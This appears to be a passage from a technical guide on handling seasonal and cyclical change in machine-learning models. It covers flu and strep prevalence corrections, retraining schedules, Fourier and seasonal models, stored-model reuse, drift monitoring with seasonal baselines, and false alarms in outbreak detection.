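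The largest of these studies concerned strep throat, a bacterial infection. In *Improved Diagnostic Accuracy of Group A Streptococcal Pharyngitis*, Fine, Nizet and Mandl used data from 82,062 visits for sore throat by patients aged 15 and over at a chain of US retail clinics. They compared the Centor score, which counts signs such as fever and the absence of a cough, with a version adjusted for local incidence.

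The adjustment can raise or lower a patient's estimated risk. Doctors wouldn't usually test someone with just a sore throat and a fever, but a test is worthwhile if strep is common nearby. According to The Beacon Newspapers' *Tracking diseases may improve diagnoses*, the researchers calculated that the adjustment could find 62,000 missed cases a year in the United States and spare more than 166,000 patients unnecessary antibiotics.

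Those numbers are small compared with the 10.5 million annual visits for suspected strep throat. The change would help about 2% of patients, and the usual score would lead to the same result for the rest. The figures are also extrapolated from past records, on the assumption that doctors would follow the adjusted score.

In *Participatory Medicine*, a later study, Fine, Nizet and Mandl built a score for use at home from local incidence and symptoms that patients can report themselves. The data came from 71,776 patients at a national chain of clinics between 2006 and 2008. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Home tool can help identify strep throat* (2013) reports an estimate that the score could prevent 230,000 visits a year. However, everyone in the data had chosen to visit a clinic, and people deciding at home whether to go may have a different risk of strep throat.

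As with the flu series, the figure has to describe the model's own patients, so for people with a sore throat, the prior is the share who have strep. *Standardization of Epidemiological Surveillance of Group A Streptococcal Pharyngitis* warns that people sometimes use "prevalence" for the share of sore throats that test positive, and recommends calling that share "prevalence of positive tests". A local series may also be consistently higher or lower than a particular clinic's share. If the clinic has diagnoses from past seasons, the operator can estimate the difference and adjust for it.

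The main practical obstacle is that prevalence data arrive late. The Beacon Newspapers report that MinuteClinic, a chain of retail clinics, did not record its test results in real time. Flu-like illness grew by about 36% a week as a share of US outpatient visits in the three weeks before its December 2025 peak. At that rate, a week-old figure is about a quarter too low, and a two-week-old figure is almost half too low.

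### Choosing between the two

The best source for the prevalence figure often depends on the number of patients. With the 85% classifier and a prevalence near 10%, the operator needs about 900 recent patients to estimate prevalence with a standard error of 2 percentage points. A small clinic would take months to see that many, and the season would have changed by then, so a recent local surveillance figure is usually better.

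Surveillance is also better when a condition is rare, or when a new strain or another infection may have changed the symptoms. If 0.6% of patients have flu, as among US specimens in early July 2026, estimating that prevalence without labels to a standard error of 0.3 percentage points would take about 30,000 patients.

The model's own predictions are a better basis for estimating prevalence than public data at a large hospital with a good classifier and stable symptoms, particularly if an outbreak is too local or too recent to appear in public data. Outside medicine, they are often the only option because few data streams have a surveillance system. If the hospital can wait for a day's cases before acting on the predictions, a simple batch estimate may be enough. Otherwise, the regression method is easier to try first because it leaves the original model unchanged and produces a prevalence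 figure the operator can inspect.

An operator with prevalence estimates from both surveillance and the model's predictions can average them, weighting each by 1 divided by its squared error. Suppose the surveillance estimate is 14%, with a typical error of 3 points, and the model's estimate from 100 patients is 10%, with a standard error of 6 points. The combined estimate is 13.2%. With 1,000 patients, the model's estimate would get more weight, and the combined estimate would be about 11%.

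Averaging the two prevalence estimates makes sense only if they roughly agree. If the model's predictions for 1,000 patients imply a prevalence of 23% but surveillance data suggest 10%, the gap is too large to be chance. Either the clinic's patients differ from those in the surveillance data or the model's error rates have changed, and the operator should test a sample of patients before correcting any predictions.

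## Retraining, time features and separate seasonal models

A prevalence correction doesn't change the relation the model learned between symptoms and disease. If that relation changes with the season, as when pollen raises the risk of asthma attacks for some patients and not others, the operator has to change the model itself, by retraining it on newer data, giving it the date as an input, or keeping separate models for different parts of the cycle. All of these need labeled cases, and most need cases from several complete cycles.

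### Why retraining lags behind a cycle

A model fitted to recent cases takes its base rate from those cases, which are already out of date. If the training window covers the last W months, the cases in it are W/2 months old on average. Labels that take d months to arrive add another d months. If the operator retrains every R months, the model also ages by R/2 months on average before its replacement arrives. The total lag is

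d + W/2 + R/2.

If a model is retrained monthly on three months of data and labels arrive a month late, the lag is three months, so the model's base rate in January is roughly October's.

Averaging over the window also flattens the cycle. For an annual wave with amplitude A, the window shrinks the amplitude by the factor k = sin(πW/12) / (πW/12). If φ is the lag expressed as an angle, the error in the base rate is a wave with amplitude

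A √(1 + k² − 2k cos φ).

The table gives this error as a multiple of A. A model that always predicted the yearly average would score 1.00.

| Training window | Labels at once, weekly retraining | Labels a month late, monthly retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| 3 months | 0.79 | 1.35 |
| 6 months | 1.22 | 1.52 |
| 12 months | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A six-month window is the worst choice in both columns, because the model enters each winter with a base rate learned mostly in summer. A 12-month window contains every season once, so the model has no seasonal lag, but it uses the yearly average as its base rate in every month. It still follows a long-term trend, with a lag of about six months.

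Training on all past data has nearly the same effect as training on a 12-month window. After t years, an incomplete final cycle can shift the average by at most about A/(πt), where A is half the difference between the seasonal peak and trough. At a clinic where flu prevalence varies between 4% and 16%, that is less than one percentage point after two and a half years. The model no longer lags behind the seasons, but it treats January and July alike unless its inputs differ between the two months.

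A one-month window looks best when labels arrive immediately, but it contains few cases. A clinic with 100 patients a week would see about 430 in a month. If prevalence is 10%, 43 of them would have flu, which is too few to refit a model with hundreds of inputs. A workable compromise is to fit the model to whole years and use the latest month only to update its intercept, the constant that raises or lowers everyone's odds. With 430 patients, the standard error of the prevalence is about 1.4 percentage points.

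### Two hospitals in Perth

The most detailed comparison of retraining schedules comes from Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used records of 409,307 emergency visits from July 2018 to June 2024. Their model predicts at triage, the first assessment on arrival, whether the hospital will admit a child. They used the first year of data only for training, then simulated using the model over the next five years under ten schedules, ranging from weekly retraining to none.

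The main measure was the bed error, the gap between the expected and actual number of admissions each day. The expected number is the sum of the patients' predicted probabilities of admission, so three children with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 count as 1.2 beds. Actual admissions averaged about 38 a day.

| Retraining | Mean daily bed error | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 | 2.14 |
| Every two weeks | 2.61 | 2.17 |
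| Monthly | 2.73 | 2.15 |
| Every two months | 2.88 | 2.15 |
| Quarterly | 3.69 | 2.48 |
| Half-yearly | 3.53 | 2.55 |
| Yearly | 4.08 | 2.96 |
| Every two years | 3.94 | 2.82 |
| Every three years | 5.86 | 4.50 |
| Never | 7.69 | 8.06 |

Errors did not differ significantly between weekly, fortnightly and monthly retraining. Monthly retraining needs a quarter of the computing that weekly retraining does, but the saving is small because one retraining takes about five minutes on four high-end processors.

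Quarterly retraining has a higher mean error than half-yearly retraining but a lower median, so a few very bad periods explain its poor average. The table is therefore weak evidence that retraining every six months is better than every three. The two-year schedule's narrow advantage over the yearly one is probably also luck. It retrains only twice in the simulation, so its result depends heavily on the dates of those retrainings.

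Most of the harm to the unchanged model came from a lasting shift. Its bed error rose from 2.73 in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, and its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.799. A purely seasonal error would have risen and fallen every year. The decline became marked in early 2022, when Western Australia had its largest number of COVID-19 cases. From then on, the model predicted too few admissions. The hospital admitted 19.4% of its emergency patients in 2021 and 21.3% in 2023.

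Updating only the model's intercept, instead of retraining the whole model, might have removed part of this error. The unchanged model's calibration intercept averaged 0.32, against an ideal of 0, so the true odds of admission were roughly 1.4 times the predicted odds. The update would have corrected the average, but the simulation tested only full retraining.

The quarterly results for the weekly schedule show a possible seasonal effect. Averaged over the five years, the error was 3.2 beds from July to September, the southern winter, and 2.1 from April to June. However, much of the difference comes from the winter quarter of 2021, when the error was 5.0. The error was also closely related to how much the number of visits varied from day to day, which suggests that erratic demand increased the error more than winter itself did.

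The second study covers a hospital that treats both adults and children. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), Williams, Sinha and colleagues trained a model on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017, then tested it on each quarter from 2018 to 2023. Without retraining, the mean bed error was 7.42. Half-yearly retraining reduced it to 4.02 and quarterly retraining to 4.48, according to the results table; the abstract swaps the two figures. The difference between the schedules was not significant.

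Here each retraining used all the data since 2016. The AUROC of the retrained models rose over the six years, but so did their bed error. Williams and colleagues suggest that data reflecting recent changes in who came and whom the hospital admitted made up too small a share of the growing training set. The listed inputs also include no date, so the model could pick up seasonal changes only through inputs such as patients' complaints.

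The two hospitals' bed errors are not comparable. At the mixed hospital, the error in the training data was 0.04 beds a day, which is possible only if overpredictions on some days cancelled out underpredictions on others, so it measures persistent bias over a whole quarter. At the children's hospital, even perfect probabilities would miss a single day's admissions by nearly four beds on average, because of chance alone. The reported errors are lower than that, which suggests that some errors cancelled out there too, perhaps within each week.

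Neither study separates the effect of the season from that of a long-term trend or COVID-19. Doing so would require measuring the unchanged model's error in the same months of several ordinary years. The studies do support regular retraining where a population is changing, but in both, the hospital learns the outcome within hours or days. If the outcome were death within 30 days, an operator who retrained weekly would still have no complete labels from the past month.

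### Giving the model the date

A model can learn a seasonal pattern from several years of data if its inputs include the date in a suitable form. The day of the year is a poor choice for many models because December 31 is day 365 and January 1 is day 1, so two neighboring days have values at opposite ends of the scale. The usual solution is to replace the day number d with two inputs,

s = sin(2πd/365.24) and c = cos(2πd/365.24).

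Together, s and c place each date on a circle, so December 31 is next to January 1. January 1 is close to the point (s, c) = (0, 1), early April is at (1, 0), and early July is opposite January.

In a logistic regression, the terms enter as

log odds = β₀ + β·x + a·s + b·c.

The sum a·s + b·c is a single wave with amplitude √(a² + b²), and the relative values of a and b determine the date of its peak. With a = 0 and b = 1, for example, the odds are 2.7 times the midpoint value at the start of January and 0.37 times that value in early July.

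One pair of terms can produce only a smooth annual wave. Adding pairs that complete two, three or more cycles a year allows a narrower peak. A pair with N cycles a year can represent features about 26/N weeks wide, so a five-week flu peak needs about five pairs, or ten coefficients. With data from only three or four winters, a model with that many coefficients can easily fit the peculiarities of one year.

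In the formula above, the date changes every patient's odds by the same factor, so the date terms act as a learned version of the prior-odds correction. For the asthma example, the model also needs products such as "pollen allergy × s", so that the risk rises in spring only for patients with the allergy. Decision trees and neural networks can learn such combinations without having the products added by hand.

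Date terms fail when a season does not fall on its usual dates. Suppose 5% of a clinic's patients normally have flu in November and 30% in January, but one year the epidemic comes two months early, reversing the two figures. For a patient whose symptoms are four times as common with flu as without it, the model would give a 17% probability of flu in November, when the correct figure is 63%. In January it would make the opposite error. The date terms have the same values every year, so the model cannot detect from them that the epidemic has come early.

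For a smooth wave, a seasonal curve makes predictions worse than using no curve once it is out of phase by more than one-sixth of a cycle. The limit is smaller for a narrow peak. Date terms therefore work better for cycles with regular timing, such as office hours or daylight, than for flu, whose timing varies.

An operator can often replace or supplement the date with a measurement that moves with the season, such as last week's share of positive local tests for flu or the daily pollen count for asthma. Both would rise early in an early season. In the children's hospital study, Williams and colleagues propose adding school holidays and other environmental or epidemiological indicators. Such inputs have to be available each time the model runs, and a change in who gets tested can alter what the share of positive tests means.

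### One training run, several models

With a separate model for each season, the season doesn't have to be an input. The simplest version trains one model on winter data and another on summer data. Each model is then trained on only part of the data, and the operator has to decide when one season ends and the next begins.

In *Semi-Cyclic Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Eichner, Koren and colleagues (2019) studied a case where the order of the data causes additional harm. In stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, the training program takes an example, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. The method normally relies on examples in random order, but in federated learning, as with Google's phone keyboard, they arrive in a daily cycle.

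The analysis divides each cycle into m blocks, such as six blocks of four hours. Each block supplies n examples from its own distribution, and the whole cycle repeats K times. If the examples came in random order, the excess loss compared with the best single model would be at most proportional to

B / √(Kmn),

where B limits the size of the model's parameters. With examples in blocks, no method that uses only the gradients of the current examples can guarantee an excess loss below a constant times

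B / K.

The second formula depends on the number of cycles, however many examples each one contains. Training may have to alternate between daytime and nighttime data many times to reach a compromise between them, and a four-day run allows only four rounds. Eichner and colleagues cite a keyboard model that Google trained for 1.2 million steps over four or five days. With four cycles of 300,000 steps each, the worst-case guarantee is about 270 times weaker than with random order, ignoring constant factors. For an annual cycle, five years of streaming data would count as only five cycles.

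Their remedy is to keep the single training run but save a separate model for each block. The model for midnight to 4 a.m. is the average of all the parameter values the run passed through during those hours, across every day. The models' guaranteed excess loss, averaged over the blocks, is again proportional to B/√(Kmn) and doesn't grow with the number of blocks. A developer could save a model for every hour without weakening the accuracy guarantee, though storing and distributing the models takes work.

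This guarantee compares the saved models with the best single model for the whole cycle, which is a weak standard for seasonal data for the same reason it was weak for prevalence corrections. Training a separate model on each block can approach the best model for that block, but with m blocks, each model has only 1/m of the examples. For six blocks, the error bound is about 2.4 times as large. If the developer doesn't know how different the blocks are, a third method runs both kinds of training and gives more weight to whichever has had the lower loss in each block, which nearly matches both guarantees.

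Eichner and colleagues tested these methods on classifying the 1.6 million tweets in Sentiment140 as positive or negative. They divided the tweets into six four-hour blocks over ten simulated days, and removed some so that two-thirds were positive around midnight and one-third around noon. A single model trained on this stream kept shifting toward the balance of the latest block, which lowered its accuracy on the others. Models saved separately for each block consistently did better, and matched or exceeded a model trained on the same tweets in random order. Models trained entirely separately for each block improved more slowly.

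The result has limited generality. The blocks differed mainly through an artificial label shift, so a prior-odds correction, which the experiment did not include, might have produced much of the same gain. The simulated days also repeated exactly. The theory assumes that the loss is convex, which rules out most neural networks, and that the block is known for every prediction.

A hospital that stores its records can avoid the ordering problem by shuffling them before training. It would still get a single model for all seasons, so it might want separate models anyway.

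### When day turns gradually into night

Real populations rarely switch at the boundary of a four-hour block. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Diurnal or Nocturnal?*, describe the phones available at time t as a changing mixture of two groups:

D_t = q(t) × D_day + (1 − q(t)) × D_night.

The share q(t) rises and falls smoothly over the day. Zhu and colleagues found that smooth change matched the behavior of working federated systems better than abrupt blocks did.

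Zhu and colleagues use a multi-branch network, in which all groups share most layers and each group has its own small branch. Training alternates between estimating which group each phone belongs to and updating the branches accordingly. The estimate combines the phone's data with a temporal prior, an initial probability based on the time of day. The researchers tested the method on handwritten characters, small photographs and next-word prediction, and report that it significantly improved the final model. The temporal prior contributed much of the gain.

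A phone's own data can outweigh the prior, which is useful for cycles with uncertain timing. With flu, patients in an unusually early epidemic might still reach the winter branch because their records resemble those of earlier winter patients. However, this example extrapolates from phones to clinics, and a method built for two recurring groups would handle a new strain poorly if its patients resembled neither group.

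### Fourier learning

Separate models treat time as a set of compartments. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Fourier Learning with Cyclical Data*, instead build one model whose predictions change continuously over the cycle:

f(x, t) = b₀(x) + Σ [a_n(x) sin(2πnt/T) + b_n(x) cos(2πnt/T)],

where the sum runs from n = 1 to N. This resembles a regression with sine and cosine terms, except that the coefficients a_n and b_n are functions of the inputs x. A neural network calculates them for each case. For a patient with a pollen allergy they could produce a large annual swing in the risk of asthma, and for another patient almost none, so the method can represent a concept shift.

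The developer replaces the last layer of an existing network. The new layer produces 2N + 1 numbers, multiplies them by the sine and cosine values for the current time, and adds the results. If all the seasonal coefficients are zero, only b₀(x) remains, which is the ordinary model.

A simple example shows the difference from other methods. The value to predict is sin(2πt/T), with a period T of ten steps and one observation per step. An online learner, which updates from the latest data, predicts a wave of the right shape, but late. If it repeats the previous value, it is one-tenth of a cycle behind, and its error has an amplitude of 0.62. Two separate models, one for each half of the cycle, each predict a constant. Their typical (root-mean-square) error is at best 0.31, compared with 0.71 for a single constant. Fourier learning only has to estimate the coefficient of the first sine term,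 which is 1, and its predictions are then almost exact.

The example favors Fourier learning because the target is a sine wave. A larger simulation with 50 cycles also favors it because the true pattern is a sum of six sine waves. In that simulation, Fourier learning had by far the lowest error, while the online learner barely improved from the first cycle to the last.

Fourier learning was again the most accurate method on Sentiment140, with four blocks a day and artificially altered shares of positive tweets. Adding the time of day as an ordinary input was no better than online learning without it. The separate models did worse, partly because they had to be smaller to keep the number of parameters similar across methods.

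The most realistic test used a commercial recommender system to predict conversions, such as a purchase after seeing an advertisement. Most of the researchers worked at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The data covered three months, with 30 to 60 million examples a day. The Fourier model used 112 frequencies, with periods from six hours to 28 days, including a daily and a weekly cycle. The final prediction gave equal weight to the Fourier model and the original one, in case the data were not strictly periodic.

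Fourier learning improved the AUC (also called AUROC) by more than 0.1% over every alternative in each of the three months. The alternatives included an ordinary time-of-day input, six partly separate models and a larger version of the original network. None of them improved on the original network by more than 0.02%, about the size of the random variation between runs. Yang, Xiong and colleagues estimate that a gain of 0.1% may be worth millions of dollars a month at this scale.

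Such a gain would be hard to notice at a clinic. Calibration did not improve either. The ratio of predicted to actual conversions in the first month was 0.992 with Fourier learning and 0.993 without. These are monthly averages, so they could hide hour-to-hour changes in calibration.

The method assumes that the operator knows the period T and that the data repeat exactly. If a flu season comes six weeks early, the sine and cosine values still follow the calendar, so the model makes the same mistake as one with ordinary date terms. Mixing in the original model reduces that mistake but does not remove it. The convergence guarantee also gets stronger with more complete cycles. Three months of data contain about 90 daily cycles, but collecting 90 annual cycles would take 90 years.

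### Learned tables for forecasting

PAMod, the forecasting method of Zhou and colleagues, represents a cycle with a learned table instead of sine waves. For a cycle of L steps, the table holds two sets of numbers for each position t mod L, one to adjust the forecast's mean and one to adjust its variance. Each series has its own variance entries, so the model can represent one meter whose readings become erratic in the evening and another whose readings stay steady.

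Zhou and colleagues compared PAMod with nine recent methods on 12 datasets of electricity use, traffic, weather and similar series. PAMod had the lowest error in 19 of 24 comparisons. In a separate test on hourly electricity data, the mean squared error was 0.136 with the learned tables, 0.145 when sine functions replaced them, and 0.181 with no adjustment for the cycle.

A table can represent an abrupt change, such as the start of the working day, that a few sine waves would blur. But each entry is estimated only from data at its own position in the cycle. Five years of weekly data with an annual cycle provide five observations for each of the 52 weeks, whereas all 260 weeks help estimate the two coefficients of a sine wave. A table therefore suits daily and weekly cycles better than annual ones.

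The cycle length also has to be right. On the same electricity data, a 24-hour cycle length did much better than lengths that matched no real cycle, and 168 hours, a full week, did best. Zhou and colleagues recommend using autocorrelation to find the length.

### Bringing back old models

If a condition returns at unpredictable times, an operator can store what the model learned each time and retrieve it when the data look similar again. Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, described a family of algorithms that keep a window of recent examples they treat as reliable, store descriptions of past conditions, and reuse a description when its condition returns. A set of rules monitors performance and controls both the window and the reuse. Without the stored descriptions, a learner needs as many new examples each time a condition returns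 as it did the first time.

Recognizing the condition is the difficult part. Some systems wait for a detector to signal a change, then test each stored model on recent labeled cases and reuse the most accurate one. *AiGAS-dEVL-RC* (2025) traces later work on choosing a model faster and deciding which models are worth storing. *Fingerprinting Concepts in Data Streams with Supervised and Unsupervised Meta-Information* (2026) proposes summarizing each condition's inputs and labels in a stored "fingerprint" and comparing new data with it.

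ShiftEx, a federated learning system presented in *Shift Happens* (Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2025), keeps a registry of models, each with a profile of the data it suits. When a group of devices produces inputs close to a stored profile, the system reuses that model, and otherwise it trains a new one. This matching doesn't require central access to labels. On benchmark datasets, accuracy was 5.5 to 12.9 percentage points higher than with earlier federated methods. The paper leaves out concept shift because detecting it usually requires labels, so ShiftEx would use the same model for two winters with similar patients but different risks.

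How much reuse can help depends on how often conditions return. Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, analyze the simplest case, in which the learner tracks an average that switches among M values. Over T observations with S switches and noise of size σ, starting again after each switch leads to a total error of the order of

σ√(ST),

while perfect reuse of old data reduces it to

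σ√(MT).

With four seasonal conditions over ten years, M = 4 and S is about 40, so perfect reuse would cut the error by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

In practice, reuse is imperfect because the learner notices each switch late. Some summer observations end up in a block that it treats as winter, and they bias the estimate each time it reuses that block. Gafni and colleagues show that these small errors can accumulate, so the best amount of reuse is less than the maximum. Their algorithm therefore limits the total influence of each old block. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it performs as well as perfect reuse if there are no more than about √T switches, which is about 60 for ten years of daily data. The theory assumes that the same average returns exactly, but the average differs from one flu season to the next.

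How quickly a model could relearn the condition also matters. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Recall or Relearn?* with a tabular foundation model, a network that predicts new cases from labeled examples supplied with them and needs no retraining. Their system, MICE, stores sets of examples from earlier conditions. After each batch of 100 cases, it gives more weight to the sets that would have predicted the last labeled batch well. It also compares its results with those of a plain window of recent cases, and relies more on the window when the stored sets don't help.

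In simulations, the model needed only 50 cases to learn some conditions and more than 1,000 to learn others. For conditions that take about 200 cases to learn, stored examples added only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy over starting from scratch after each detected change. For the hardest conditions, which also returned most often, the gain reached 8.5 points. A clinic that sees 100 patients a week collects 200 cases in two weeks but needs ten weeks to collect 1,000, and by then much of the season has passed. Storage is therefore most useful for complicated conditions at small sites.

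Accuracy also depends on where the boundaries between conditions are set. When the stored sets matched the true conditions, they improved accuracy by 3.1 points. Moving the boundaries by 200 cases turned that gain into a loss of 3.7 points. MICE avoids much of this problem by detecting the boundaries itself, but an operator who defines winter as December to February every year could misplace them.

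Gains on real data were smaller. Across 29 streams, MICE averaged 0.58 points above a window of the last 1,000 cases. It did better on 24 of them and was never more than 0.23 points worse. Its largest gain, 4.7 points, was on a stream with a daily cycle. A window of the last 3,000 cases, which takes less computation, beat a version of MICE on 21 of the 29 streams. MICE still had the higher average because it won by wide margins where conditions changed sharply. A longer window is therefore the better option to try first.

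MICE also needs the labels for each batch by the time it predicts the next one. If diagnoses take six weeks, the latest labeled batch comes from a different part of the flu season, and the system could retrieve the wrong examples.

### Choosing an approach

The choice depends on how soon labels arrive, how many complete cycles the data contain and how regular the cycle is. In the table below, labels are "prompt" if the shortest window with enough cases gives a total lag, d + W/2 + R/2, of less than one-sixth of a cycle. This limit is two months for an annual cycle and four hours for a daily one, so labels that are prompt for an annual cycle can be late for a daily one.

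The number of cycles is a rough guide, and an irregular cycle needs more.

| Labels | Complete cycles | Timing | First approach to try | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Fewer than two | Not yet known | Retrain regularly on all the data and update the intercept from the latest cases | Cannot anticipate the next season |
| Prompt | Two or three | Appears regular | Retrain on whole cycles, with one pair of sine and cosine terms | May mistake one unusual year for a pattern |
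| Prompt | Four or more | Regular | Several pairs of terms, Fourier learning or a model for each part of the cycle | Fails if the period is wrong or changes |
| Prompt | Four or more | Irregular | Inputs that move with the season, a longer recent window, then stored models | May retrieve a model for the wrong condition |
| Late | Fewer than four | Any | Train on whole cycles and correct prevalence without labels | Cannot repair a concept shift |
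| Late | Four or more | Regular | Date terms, or seasonal models chosen by the calendar | Errors stay hidden until the labels arrive |
| Late | Four or more | Irregular | Inputs that move with the season, plus a prevalence correction without labels | Depends on timely outside data and stable symptoms |

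## Monitoring a model whose inputs are expected to vary

A model that handles the seasons well can still fail when a laboratory changes its units or a software update empties a field the model relies on. The operator has to notice such faults in data that would be changing anyway.

The usual tool is a drift test, which compares recent inputs or predictions with a reference set and raises an alarm if they differ too much. If the reference set is all of the training data, the test will raise an alarm every winter. At the invented clinic, the classifier predicts flu for 78% of patients in January, compared with 50% across the training data. With 430 patients in the month, that gap is nearly 12 standard errors. The same test can miss a real failure. If a fault in January made the classifier predict flu for only half the patients, the rate would match the training data.

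A reference set that moves with the data can hide a lasting fault, because the faulty data become part of the reference. Suppose a test compares each week with the previous four, and a broken temperature feed shifts one input by a fixed amount. In the first week, the test measures the whole shift. In the second, it measures three-quarters of the shift, because one of the four reference weeks is already faulty. By the fifth week, all four are faulty and the test measures no shift.

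### Comparing payments with the same hours

Patrick Baier and Stanimir Dragiev describe an intermediate approach in *The Upper-Rhine Artificial Intelligence Symposium UR-AI 2021*, edited by Schäfer and Quint (2021). Their example is an online payment provider whose model estimates the risk that a customer allowed to pay later will not pay. The provider may not learn the outcome for weeks, so the monitoring system tracks the model's inputs instead.

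At regular intervals, the system takes the last n requests and, for each input, calculates the Wasserstein distance between the values in those requests and the values in the training data. This distance is the smallest average amount by which one set of values would have to move to match the other. If it exceeds a threshold, the system alerts an operator.

Baier and Dragiev simulated an input that follows a daily cycle, the number of transactions in the past hour. When they compared live data with all the training data, the distance between the two rose and fell during the day, even with a window of 1,000 requests. They then compared live data only with training data from the same time of day (just before 2 p.m., for example), and the distance stayed low throughout.

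A rough calculation shows why the first comparison works badly. Suppose the input follows a smooth daily wave between 600 and 1,400. At the peak, recent values are all close to 1,400, so their distance from the pooled data is about 400. When the wave passes through 1,000, the distance is still about 255, because the pooled data cover the whole day and the recent data cover only part of it. The operator would need a threshold above 400 to avoid an alarm every day. A fault that raised the input from 1,000 to 1,300 would then go undetected, because the distance would be only about 330.

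The number of requests in the window also matters. In another simulation, Baier and Dragiev found that a window of 10 requests gave large distances even when nothing had changed, while a window of 1,000 avoided this but was slow to reveal a real change. They recommend the smallest window that keeps the distance low on unchanged data.

The system checks each input separately, so it can miss a change in the relationship between inputs. It can also miss a table that has stopped updating, if the old values still have the usual distribution.

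### What a seasonal baseline costs

Comparing inputs only with those from the same point in earlier cycles leaves less reference data. A separate baseline for each hour of the day uses 1/24 of the training data, and one for each hour of the week uses 1/168. For an annual cycle, a clinic with 100 patients a week has only 100 reference patients for a given week from each earlier year. Including the three weeks on either side raises this to 700, but blurs the rapid rise of an epidemic.

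The method also needs data from at least one complete earlier cycle, and one cycle is not enough to estimate how much the same week varies from year to year. A fault that went unnoticed last winter will be part of this winter's baseline.

A seasonal baseline misleads when the timing of the season changes, as it often does with flu. When flu came early in November 2026, a test comparing the data with the same weeks of 2025 would have raised an alarm even if every data feed was working. The alarm would still have been a useful warning not to rely on the previous year's prevalence, but an engineer looking for a software fault would have found none.

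For a disease like flu, the operator can add a second baseline that follows the epidemic instead of the calendar. For example, the operator can compare the third week after local flu tests pass 5% positive with the third week after they passed 5% in earlier years. If the data look unusual by date but normal by epidemic week, the season has probably just come early.

### False alarms from repeated tests

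Even with a perfect baseline, frequent testing produces false alarms. When there is no shift, a test at the 5% level still raises an alarm 5% of the time. Fifty-two independent weekly tests therefore produce an average of 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year, and the chance of at least one is 93%. If the operator tests 14 inputs separately each week, the average is 36 a year.

A stricter significance level reduces false alarms but misses more real shifts. At the 0.5% level, a single test run weekly gives a false alarm about once every four years. But in a given week, a one-sided test at that level detects a shift of three standard errors 66% of the time, compared with 91% at the 5% level.

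*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured false alarms for five common detectors on about 30,000 census records with 14 features. Singh drew 30 daily batches at random from the same records, so every alarm was false, and repeated the experiment five times for each batch size. In a separate experiment, the ages in the data rose gradually by up to 20 years over ten days.

The population stability index (PSI) compares histograms, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) compare all the inputs jointly. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell recent cases from reference cases. The first four numeric columns give the average number of days, out of 30, with a false alarm. The last column gives the share of days with an alarm during the 20-year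 shift in age.

| Detector | 50 cases a day | 100 | 200 | 500 | Real shift detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 74% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 46% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0% |

PSI did badly on small batches because its usual threshold of 0.2 doesn't change with the number of cases. With ten equal bins and a large reference set, the index for a batch of n cases averages about 9/n by chance alone. That is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.018 for 500, and nearly empty bins raise it further. A clinic that used PSI to check its data on 100 patients a week could expect an alarm almost every week.

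Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, greatly reduced false alarms. But in the paper's tables, the counts with and without the correction are identical at every batch size. The uncorrected KS counts are also suspiciously low, since fourteen independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm on about 15 days in 30. The software may therefore have applied a correction in both versions.

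The batches had no seasonal cycle, so these figures cover only alarms due to chance. With a pooled reference set, ordinary seasonal change would cause more alarms, in runs of consecutive weeks.

### Thresholds from outbreak surveillance

Public-health agencies have long had to distinguish unusual weeks from normal seasonal variation. Their simplest method compares the current count with counts from the same week in earlier years. *Comparing malaria early detection methods in a declining transmission setting*, which uses data from northwestern Ethiopia, includes thresholds of this kind: the mean plus two standard deviations, and the 75th and 85th percentiles.

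The percentile thresholds are designed to be sensitive: 15% of ordinary weeks exceed the 85th percentile, or about eight weeks a year. If counts follow a bell curve, a threshold of the mean plus two standard deviations gives 1.2 false alarms a year, but about 3.7 when an agency estimates the mean and standard deviation from only five earlier values.

Farrington and colleagues' algorithm, which England and Wales adopted in the early 1990s, reduces this problem by using more weeks. It takes a seven-week window centered on the current week in each of the past five years, giving 35 reference weeks. Noufaily and colleagues later revised it to cut the number of false reports, in *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems* (2013). Their version uses all the weeks of the past five years and models the season explicitly. *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized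 linear model* gives the formula as

log μ_i = θ + βt_i + δ_j(t_i).

Here μ_i is the expected count in week i, θ is a constant, β is a long-term trend, and δ is a seasonal adjustment that takes one of ten values depending on the time of year. The algorithm gives less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, so that an old outbreak does not raise the threshold for detecting a new one.

It then calculates an exceedance score,

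X = (observed − expected) / (threshold − expected),

and flags the week if X is at least 1. The threshold is usually the count that an ordinary week would exceed only 0.5% of the time. If the expected count is 20 and the threshold is 36, a week with 44 cases scores 24/16 = 1.5.

*Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2016) compared the original algorithm with two forms of the revision on 959 diseases. Because nobody knows exactly when an outbreak began in real data, the study separated each disease's history into a baseline and outbreaks, then added the outbreaks back a year later. The original algorithm wrongly flagged 1.63% of weeks without an outbreak, and the revised forms flagged 0.76% and 0.87%. Across 959 diseases, that is about 16 false flags a week instead of seven or eight.

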